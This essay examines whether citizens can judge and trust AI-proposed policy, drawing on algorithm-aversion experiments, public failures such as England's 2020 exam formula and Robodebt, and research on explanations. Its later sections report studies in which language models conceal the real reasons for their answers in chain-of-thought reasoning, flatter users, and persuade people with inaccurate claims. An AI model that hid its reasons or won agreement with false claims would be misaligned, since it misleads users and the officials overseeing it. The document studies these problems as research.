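Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction later even if they couldn't have made it themselves. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens. This sign carries over to AI better than the others, since using it doesn't require knowing how the system works. An AI could build a record by forecasting next year's petrol sales, though that record would be much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2060.

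Goldman also thinks it reasonable to infer that people trained by proven experts have similar expertise. It is less clear that a new AI model deserves credit for its predecessor's record, because it may have been trained differently and have different faults.

### Are human experts any easier to judge?

Laypeople can't judge human experts very well either. Hardwig thinks they can detect only the more obvious quacks, and Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople who try to choose between disagreeing experts won't reliably end up with better-justified beliefs. Human experts also share errors, because they often learn from the same people, and a whole field can have the same bias. If citizens accept advice from economists whose models they can't follow, it seems arbitrary to reject an AI's advice merely because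 they can't follow its reasoning.

Citizens who cannot check advice on their own still benefit from arrangements that make human experts more careful. An economist who invents data can lose her job and reputation, and a doctor can lose the licence to practise. Rivals can build careers on finding each other's mistakes. Hardwig writes that bias matters less among peers because they can test one another's arguments, so biased colleagues "will be found out". These checks often fail, as the cancer-drug studies suggest, but they give a layperson some reason to trust a claim that has survived years of attack from rivals.

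An AI has no career to lose by giving bad advice, though its developer can lose customers. But Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to use a model again, so developers may gain customers when their models flatter users. Competing developers have a motive to expose errors in each other's models, but the motive is weaker when their own models make the same errors.

Disagreement among human experts is also useful to citizens, who can see that the question is open and ask why. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave ChatGPT questions from a survey of almost 800 climate-policy researchers. The researchers' average answers differed between disciplines. ChatGPT's answers were less biased towards any one discipline, but it seemed to weight all information equally, whether or not it was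 relevant. It never answered "don't know" when asked about ten statements on carbon pricing. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but any system that gives a single balanced answer can hide a dispute among experts.

An AI is easier to examine than a human expert in one respect. Researchers can ask it for voting advice 36,300 times, posing as a different voter each time, which they could not do with a professor. Such experiments have already revealed flattery and shared errors. If independent researchers have full access to a system and no stake in the results, their tests could partly make up for the careers and professional sanctions that AIs lack. Citizens would then be trusting the researchers, whom they could judge by Anderson's criteria.

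## How has trust in expert systems been built and lost?

People often trust an algorithm more than a person until they see it make mistakes. They then give up on it sooner than they would on a person who made worse ones. This pattern comes from experiments with a few dollars at stake. Trust in real systems has been less predictable. England dropped an exam-grading formula four days after publishing the grades it produced, while people keep consulting weather forecasters who make mistakes every week.

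### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people whether they would rather bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants and a model used the same data, such as test scores and work experience, to estimate how well past business students had done. In 15 practice rounds, some participants saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and others skipped the practice. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus in ten more rounds.

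The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's average errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in forecasts about business students, and almost twice as large when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both human and model forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the fourth, the difference could be due to chance.

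In the first experiment, seeing the model's results lowered average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results barely changed participants' confidence in themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and could then revise their guess. The advice was the average guess of earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses. They measured how far each person moved towards it:

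weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved their estimates 45 per cent of the way toward the advice when it came from "an algorithm" and 30 per cent when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. People also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when they forecast the popularity of songs and predicted who would find whom attractive.

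The two results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than they chose the human. The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national-security professionals, who gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Officials who review an AI's proposals are professionals too, so they may resist good advice that the public would take.

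MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual; otherwise, they preferred a human. A carbon price is the same for everyone, so people might accept an AI's proposed rate more readily than its judgement on whether a particular driver with no bus service deserves a supplement.

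*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found a mild average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, the average person's rating of an AI would fall at roughly the 42nd percentile of ratings given to a human. The aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent studies, though it was stronger in areas such as transport and public safety. Most of this research concerned products and services, which people can usually refuse.

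In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst reports that people were also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, a minister might feel more comfortable with a $100 carbon price proposed by an AI if she could change it to $95, though such a small change would do little to protect anyone from a bad recommendation.

### Experience and information

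Citizens are more likely to meet AI at work or read about it in the news than to compare its forecasts with the results over 15 rounds. In February 2023, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested how each of these two experiences affects views on AI in public policy. They hired American workers through an online marketplace for small jobs and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had decided whether they would get a $3 task or a $1 task. The researchers actually assigned the tasks at random, and both tasks involved the same work. Some workers read eight expert comments on AI, others read eight on fashion, and all of them rated how positive the comments were. Four to seven days later, about 1,500 of the workers answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer.

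Workers managed by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but their views on AI in public policy did not change, even if the algorithm had given them the worse job. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that information did change views. Favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. People who were sceptical at first also became more supportive after reading favourable comments. Views on using AI for parole decisions barely changed.

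A worker who gets the $1 task learns that the algorithm decided against her, but not whether it was wrong. This may be why a bad experience mattered less here than in the forecasting experiments, where participants saw the right answers. The effect of information seems to conflict with the motivated reasoning that Hemesath and Tepe found among Germans, who judged an AI's performance partly by how they already felt about it. Only 15 per cent of Margalit and Raviv's participants were familiar with ChatGPT, so many may not yet have had firm opinions to defend, and views are probably harder to change now.

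Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, expect people's reactions to worsen as they learn more. They call their argument "failure by success". A government first uses AI for routine work, where it saves time and people are pleased. Encouraged, the government extends it. Over time, three problems become harder to ignore:

- *Assessability.* Officials cannot understand how the AI reaches its decisions.
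- *Dependency.* The staff who could do the work without it have left or lost their skills, so the government cannot easily go back.
- *Contestability.* People have no effective way to challenge a decision.

Each problem can grow even if the AI performs as well as before. If a finance ministry dismissed its economists because an AI designed better taxes than they did, it would have nobody left to notice if that were no longer true.

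The researchers gave 1,198 Britons short texts about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work, others described an AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest added one of the three problems to those benefits. Compared with the human version, the benefits alone raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but also raised the feeling of having lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the text mentioned a problem, this feeling rose to about 5.4, trust fell below its level in the human version, and about two-thirds of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

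The experiment supports the psychological part of the argument, since people can welcome an efficient service and still feel less in control of it. It does not show that approval turns to distrust over time, because all respondents read their texts in 2025 and no government had become dependent on AI. The comparison also favoured officials, because the human version did not emphasise their faults. Britons who had read about lost files and year-long appeals might have trusted human administration less too.

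### Exam grades and welfare debts

In 2020, the pandemic forced England to cancel A levels, the exams that largely determine university places. Teachers submitted an expected grade for each student and ranked students in each subject. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, all four UK nations then used models that combined teachers' judgements with earlier results. In a hypothetical class of 20, the teacher expects five As, but the school's past results and the students' earlier marks point to two. The two highest-ranked students get their As, and the other three drop to Bs, however good their work was.

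Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had a reason for using such a formula. According to its *A level results 2020* (2020), teachers' grades would have given an A or A* to 37.7 per cent of entries, compared with 25.2 per cent the year before. The formula reduced that share to 27.6 per cent. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reports that it lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades and raised only 2.3 per cent.

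HEPI's *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020) warned in July that a model whose details "remain obscure" would overrule teachers. Ofqual did not publish a detailed explanation until 13 August, the day students got their results, as its *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms. Four days later, after protests, the government and Ofqual restored the teachers' grades, except where the model's were higher. The UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades* cited "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes" as the reason. Ofqual conceded in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that its approach "did not command public confidence".

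The formula was not an AI, and a statistician could follow it once Ofqual had published it, but students could find fault with it without following it. They could compare a lowered grade with the one their teacher had expected and see that the difference came partly from the results of earlier students at the same school. The formula kept the national distribution of grades plausible, but that did not help a brilliant student at a school with weak past results. Restoring the teachers' grades meant accepting results that Ofqual had called "implausibly high", according to Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020). The protesters evidently preferred generous grades from people who knew the students to more consistent grades from a formula.

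Australia's Robodebt lasted far longer, though its central mistake was cruder. From 2015, the government compared the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in one half of the year and claimed benefits while out of work in the other. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she was out of work, and demand that she repay part of her benefits. To disprove the debt, she would need payslips that might be several years old.

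The government stopped relying on this averaging in November 2019, when it conceded in a test case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021, a federal judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission later called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Anyone who understood the averaging could see that it was wrong for people with irregular work, and some social workers and officials said so early on. But the debt letters arrived at different times, and the people who received them had little money and often assumed the mistake was theirs. English students, by contrast, all received their grades on the same morning and had the support of their teachers and parents.

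Both systems applied rules to individuals and did not propose policy, so their failures do not show how people would react to a general tax. They do show that a rule of thumb that is tolerable on average can be indefensible in a particular case. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* raises the further worry that public bodies now avoid useful models for fear of a backlash.

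### Invented sources and untidy code

Readers who cannot judge the reasoning in a policy report can still look up its sources. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte of an automated system for penalising jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also attributed invented words to the judge in the Robodebt test case. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and it repaid the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. Later that year, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health-workforce plan that Deloitte had written for Newfoundland and Labrador for almost C$1.6 million.

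Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both countries, and it may have been right to if other evidence supported them. But if removing a source doesn't change the conclusions, readers have to wonder whether it ever influenced those conclusions. An invented citation is a small error that anyone can confirm, but it casts doubt on every claim in the report that readers can't check.

The dispute over Imperial College London's COVID-19 model also began with faults that outsiders could find. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody changed their behaviour. The estimate influenced the government's decision to impose a lockdown a week later. At first the public could not see the code, which Ferguson described as thousands of undocumented lines written more than 13 years earlier. When the team released a tidied version of it in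 late April, programmers complained that the same inputs could produce different results, and some commentators dismissed the model altogether.

By June, Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, had run the code and obtained results very close to the published ones. This answered the charge that nobody could reproduce the findings, but it did not show that they were correct. Other researchers later varied the model's inputs and found that a handful of its 940 parameters accounted for most of the variation in its forecasts, so the estimate depended heavily on the values the team had chosen for those few. The figure of 510,000 deaths can never be tested directly, because Britain did not carry on as normal. Opponents of lockdown could therefore keep believing that the model had exaggerated, while supporters could credit lockdown with preventing the deaths.

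### Weather forecasts and central banks

Few people can follow the equations in a weather model, but anyone can compare its forecasts with the weather. A single forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain is neither right nor wrong, but over 100 such forecasts, rain should fall on about 30 days. Meteorologists publish statistics on how well their forecasts match the weather. Accuracy has improved by roughly a day per decade, so a six-day forecast today is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago.

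The public still relies on weather forecasts despite serious mistakes. In October 1987, a BBC forecaster told viewers not to worry about reports of a hurricane, hours before a storm killed 18 people in Britain. The Met Office, the national weather service, improved its warnings after an inquiry. Logg and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable with weather models because so many have used them for decades. Familiarity probably helps, but Margalit and Raviv's results give some reason to doubt that it is enough. Decades of use also gave people thousands of chances to compare forecasts with the weather.

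This record may explain why AI has entered weather forecasting with little protest. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. It is harder to follow how the AI model produces its forecasts, but they are checked against the actual weather every day, just like those of the physics-based model.

Central banks' performance takes much longer to judge. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997 to meet an inflation target set by the government, now 2 per cent. Citizens can't check its models, but they can compare published inflation with the target. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. Parliament can change the Bank's mandate, and the Treasury can override it in extreme circumstances.

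This arrangement came under strain in October 2022, when inflation reached 11.1 per cent. Dissatisfied people came to outnumber satisfied ones in the Bank's surveys, but the Bank kept its independence and its target, and inflation fell. People could see from the missed target that something had gone wrong, but not how much of it was the Bank's fault, since a war had driven up energy prices. Support for an institution can evidently outlast satisfaction with its results, at least for a few years.

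### Which mistakes do lasting damage?

The cases differ in how easily people could see mistakes, who suffered from them, how quickly anyone corrected them, and who took responsibility:

| Case | How people could spot a mistake | Who suffered | Correction | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | Comparing them with teachers' grades | Individual students | Four days | The regulator and the minister |
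| Robodebt | Finding old payslips | Individual recipients | Over three years from full rollout | Ministers defended it until the test case |
| Deloitte's Australian review | Looking up the sources | No one directly | About three months | The firm, with a partial refund |
| Imperial model | Running the code, once it was public | Potentially the whole country | Reproduced within three months | Named scientists, and ministers for the lockdown |
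| Weather forecasts | Looking outside | Many people, usually slightly | The next forecast | The weather service |
| Bank of England | Comparing inflation with the target | Everyone, some severely | Months or years | The governor |

Weather forecasts make the most visible mistakes of any system in the table, yet people still trust them, so visible mistakes alone do not destroy trust. People see those mistakes among hundreds of successful forecasts, whereas students judged the exam formula by a single set of grades. Short experience also limits the experimental evidence on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's participants saw at most 15 imperfect forecasts from an algorithm that outperformed people, and longer experience might have restored some of their confidence.

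Trust also depends on whom a mistake harms and how badly. A wrong forecast usually inconveniences many people slightly, while a wrong grade could deprive one student of a university place. Hiding mistakes can postpone the loss of trust, as happened with Robodebt, but more people are harmed in the meantime and the eventual revelation is worse. Mistakes are corrected only when someone has both the power and a reason to correct them. Ofqual and the education secretary could restore grades within days once they faced a national protest, while a welfare recipient on the phone to a call centre could put little pressure on anyone.

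Six well-known cases can't establish which of these factors matters most, particularly since the factors tend to occur together, but the cases do suggest where an AI-proposed carbon price would be vulnerable. The driver without a bus knows exactly how much she has lost, but nobody can see the emissions that the charge prevented. The charge would be easier to reverse than a lost year of university, because Parliament could lower it the following year. However, if the ministry had concealed the AI's role, voters might not know whether to blame the minister, the developer or the model.

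### Can messages raise trust in experts?

Surveys do not show a general loss of faith in experts, though public controversies can give that impression. Cologna et al. (2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a five-point scale. No country had low trust on average. Trust was lower among people with a strong "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy between groups in society.

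People trust climate scientists somewhat less than scientists in general. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, a study of 10,641 people in 26 countries, also found that trust was generally high but lower on the political right. An AI that recommended a carbon price would enter the same political dispute, however neutral its designers had tried to make it.

Researchers have tried to raise trust with short messages, with mixed results. *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large American experiment, reviews earlier attempts. Scientists who acknowledged the limits of their knowledge gained trust in one study, and so did scientists in general when they shared their data or had their findings replicated. Communicating uncertainty raised trust on average but lowered it in some studies. Messages tailored to American conservatives made no difference. In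 another study, people trusted climate scientists less after reading a message that called for changes in policy or personal behaviour. Experts may therefore lose some trust just by recommending what to do about a problem instead of only describing it, and an AI that proposes policy always makes such recommendations.

In April 2026, before collecting any data, researchers registered a plan to compare 20 ways of raising trust in climate scientists, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Three of the 20 are conversations with a chatbot. Participants in the control group will read about neckties, baseball or dance. The researchers will ask participants about their trust and offer them real money to keep or donate to a scientific society. A week later, they will test whether the five most effective messages still have an effect.

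Several of the messages describe credibility that climate scientists have earned over decades. One explains that old climate models, despite some flaws, predicted global warming remarkably well. Another (worded in the experiment's *Questionnaire*) points out that insurers rely on climate projections and lose money if these are wrong. The developer of a new AI system could not truthfully send similar messages until the system had made predictions that people could check and someone had risked money on them.

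## Do explanations help citizens judge a proposal, or only persuade them?

A government whose AI system has no track record can still explain the system's proposals. In most experiments, people trust a system more after reading an explanation. But there is little sign that people can tell good explanations from poor ones, so poor ones may raise trust too. AI systems are also better than skilled debaters at changing people's minds in a text conversation, so an AI that explains its own policy could win approval for a bad policy.

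### What a government can disclose

Suppose a finance ministry adopts the carbon price of $100 a tonne that an AI system recommended. If it promises "transparency", it could mean any of these:

| What the ministry publishes | In the carbon example | What people could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The software that produced the price | Programmers could run it and see whether they also get $100 |
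| Data and assumptions | Household emissions, the expected fall in driving, the discount rate | Economists could change one figure and recalculate the price |
| A rationale | A page on why polluters should pay and why everyone gets an equal dividend | Residents could decide whether they share the aims |
| The AI's role | A notice that an AI proposed the price and the minister approved it | Voters could ask who instructed the AI and who checked its work |

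A less technical disclosure is sometimes more useful. If a language model recommended the price, the ministry could release the billions of numbers that make up the model, but no one could learn from reading them why it recommended $100 rather than $60. A two-page list of assumptions might let an economist recalculate the price in an afternoon.

### Reasons or the full process?

In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue that governments should give the public reasons rather than the full process. They base their account of what would make people regard AI decisions as legitimate on earlier research on transparency, and did not run an experiment of their own.

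In one example, a city wants an AI to choose which buildings to renovate first. Officials must decide how to weigh the time since each building's last renovation against cost. Programmers then build the system, and officials use its recommendations. Full transparency would open all of this to the public, including the officials' discussions, the training data and the code.

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht see several ways that opening the whole decision process to the public could do harm. Officials who are being watched may hesitate to change their minds or to ask the "stupid" questions they need to ask about a technology few of them understand. Ordinary people can't find the important facts in a mass of code and data. Those who already distrust the government may suspect that it uses different code from the code it published. People who see how officials make decisions may be disappointed,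 because the process is rarely as orderly as they had imagined. A short statement of reasons can name the person responsible, and it lets people object when something looks wrong without having to monitor everything. They would still give auditors and other specialists access to the algorithm.

But officials could decide for one reason and publish another, which the literature calls window-dressing. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that powerful people may not behave so differently in private. They cite research on European Union lobbyists, who have to present serious arguments even in closed meetings. This reply is less convincing when applied to AI, because a language model can write a respectable justification for almost any decision in seconds, without having to persuade someone who may know the subject, as a lobbyist does. The official who showed the US Department of Transportation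 how to use Gemini reportedly considered this ability one of its advantages.

They admit that their analysis rests on many "assumptions and guesses". Their goal is perceived legitimacy, so a justification that satisfied the public would meet it even if the policy were bad. Whether governments have a moral duty to explain themselves is a separate question.

### Do explanations raise trust?

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared how access to an algorithm and an explanation of it affected trust in two scenarios, a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanation had a larger effect than access, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. But the effects weren't consistent across the scenarios.

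Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. According to the FORRT replication catalogue entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, they confirmed that explanations raise trust but found that access matters too. People may value access even if they never use it, perhaps because they expect someone else to use it.

The content of an explanation may have little effect on whether people trust a system. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, studied software that makes recommendations to people who use online police services. In their second experiment, with 1,005 participants, some explanations told people exactly what to do to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers conclude that explanations of any form strengthened trust and trusting behaviour, possibly because people could see that the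 government was making an effort. If so, even a poor explanation of a carbon price could increase trust in the ministry proposing it, provided people could see that the ministry had made an effort to explain.

A larger European experiment supports the same conclusion. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in areas from health to online shopping. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to let a system decide, though worries about privacy persisted. Willingness rose mainly because people felt more favourable towards the system, and less because their beliefs about it changed. An explanation that worked by informing people should have changed their beliefs more, though statistical methods for separating feelings from beliefs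 are seldom conclusive.

These experiments all concerned particular services or decisions about individuals, not general policies. A taxpayer wants to know whether a new tax is worth its cost, which is a different question from what to do after being refused a visa. The main results also concern trust and willingness to delegate, which can rise even if people get no better at recognising a bad decision.

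To find out whether explanations help people judge, researchers would have to explain both sound and flawed decisions. Suppose people who receive no explanation rate their trust in both kinds at 3 out of 5. If explanations raise both ratings to 3.5, they have only persuaded people. If they raise the rating of sound decisions to 3.5 and lower that of flawed ones to 2.5, they have helped people judge. The average rating in the second case is still 3, so an experiment that measured only the average would show no effect.

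### Why a clear explanation may mislead

A one-page summary of several hundred pages of modelling has to leave out nearly everything, and its author chooses what to keep. Suppose the ministry writes that a tonne of carbon dioxide will do $100 of damage. Any resident can understand that sentence. But if the model gave estimates from $50 to $200, depending mainly on the weight given to future people, the sentence hides the choice that largely determined the figure. A page with the full range would have been more confusing, but it would have told residents more.

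If an explanation is unfaithful, critics of the policy may also waste their effort. Suppose the AI justifies a price of $100 with an estimate of damage to harvests, and an agronomist proves that the estimate is far too high. The ministry corrects the estimate and asks the AI again. If the estimate never influenced the price, the AI may still recommend $100 and justify it with flood damage instead.

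### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Researchers can't simply compare this text with what happens inside the model, so they plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
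3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of those switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers and the reasoning mentions it for 18 of them, the rate is 60 per cent.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), a model was asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and it correctly chose the Mississippian. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor thought it was the Hohokam, the model switched. In one response, it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it said only that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds. A reader would probably find the second response more convincing, even though it gives a false claim instead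 of the real reason for the switch, which was the professor's opinion.

In early 2025, models trained to reason at length did much better on this test than older ones. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. But when a user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model cited the question as the reason it had changed its answer. Chua and Evans also asked GPT-4o to grade responses, as some developers do in training, and it preferred the unfaithful ones. Such training could therefore teach a model to hide its reasons, even if nobody intends that.

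A model's explanation can be unfaithful even when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. A model might answer yes when asked whether one city is larger than another, and yes again when the cities are swapped. Each argument could look reasonable on its own. Models trained to reason did better here too, but were still not entirely faithful.

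In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 downloadable models from nine developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Baidu. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and larger models weren't consistently better. Models acknowledged the hint 35.5 per cent of the time when it said they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9 per cent when it gave a professor's opinion, and 79.4 per cent when it gave an answer obtained through unauthorised access. As an influence on a policy proposal, a minister's preference seems closer to the professor's opinion than to the answer obtained through unauthorised access.

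These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used another AI as the judge. A second procedure, which combined keyword matching with three AI judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For one model, the two procedures gave rates of 68.3 and 98.9 per cent.

Young also compared the models' preliminary reasoning with the final answers that users read. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's downloadable model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. The gap may overstate concealment, because the researchers had asked only for a choice of one option, so the answers had little need to include an explanation. Still, a published rationale resembles the final answer more than the preliminary reasoning, so a ministry that released only the rationale could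 leave out the most revealing part.

Another way to test a model's written reasoning is to delete one sentence at a time and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 recent models. For most of the general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time, and the study calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained specially in reasoning relied more on their written steps. The tasks were school-level mathematics and deciding whether a text was positive or negative, which a capable model may be able to do without written steps. Other sentences may also have repeated the deleted step.

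Officials could plant a hint in a policy question too, by giving the AI the same carbon data twice, the second time with a note that the minister favours $60. If the recommended price fell and the second rationale did not mention the note, they would know the rationale was unfaithful. If the rationale did mention it, they would have learned only that the AI had disclosed one influence, and the test can't detect influences that nobody thinks to plant.

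### Does it matter that people know an AI wrote the argument?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a label saying that an AI wrote a text makes readers more careful, using a sample of 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as research on geoengineering or allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

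The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference small enough to be chance. Among older participants, it rose by about 3 points less. Support differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label, and the data rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, and the label did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

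The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and they corrected factual errors in the messages. The label might matter more for a tax that parties were fighting over. It also identified who wrote the argument, not who made the policy. A person may not mind an AI writing a leaflet about geoengineering but object strongly to an AI deciding to carry it out. Disclosure still helps voters know whom to question, but it is unlikely to protect them from being persuaded by a mistaken argument.

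### When the AI argues for a policy

A resident could also discuss the carbon price with the AI that proposed it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such conversations can be. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders, the best of whom could win £1,000, included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions.

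The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political subject:

| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters still trailed the AI by about 4 points. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

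The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as likely to leave people feeling they had learned a lot. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up. However, the researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so they can't be sure that false claims persuade equally well. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, so talking to them might leave people better informed.

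The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers, who worked for a firm that had raised money for the charity, raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing carbon prices without pay.

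High acceptance after an AI has explained its own policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good. Suppose the ministry invites 1,000 opponents of the carbon price to discuss it with the AI. If they respond like the participants in the experiment, about 480 will support it by the end. About as many might support it even if the AI has overestimated the fall in emissions by half, because hardly anyone would notice the error. A poll that evening would mostly measure how well the AI persuades people. The ministry would learn more from low acceptance, since people who still oppose the policy after such a discussion are probably firm in their view. A poll a year later would be a better measure of lasting acceptance, but it still wouldn't show whether the policy is good.

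Ministers also try to persuade voters and leave out awkward facts. But a minister can't hold a separate conversation with every voter, and journalists can examine a public speech more easily than a million private chats.

### The tariff formula of April 2025

Publication can help citizens a great deal when it gives experts something to check. On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of America's trading partners. His chart gave a percentage for each country, which it described as the tariffs that country charged the United States, including currency manipulation and trade barriers. Within hours, the journalist James Surowiecki noticed that the percentages matched a much simpler calculation, America's trade deficit in goods with each country divided by its imports from that country. The Office of the US Trade Representative then published its formula, which gave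 the same result:

tariff = (imports − exports) ÷ (4 × 0.25 × imports)

The 4 means that imports fall by 4 per cent when their price rises by 1 per cent. The 0.25 is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. Their product is 1, so each percentage point of tariff is supposed to cut imports by 1 per cent. If America imports goods worth 100 from a country and exports goods worth 60 to it, imports must fall by 40 per cent to close the gap, so the formula gives a tariff of 40 per cent. The government halved this to 20 per cent and set a minimum of 10 per cent for all countries.

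Economists could now examine each number. Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, objected that the government had used the wrong pass-through. The figure of 0.25 described how tariffs affect prices in shops, but the formula needed their effect on prices at the border. According to research that the government itself had cited, that figure was about 0.945:

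| | Pass-through of 0.25 | Pass-through of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in imports per point of tariff | 1% | 3.78% |
| Tariff that closes the gap | 40% | 10.6% |
| After halving | 20% | 5.3% |
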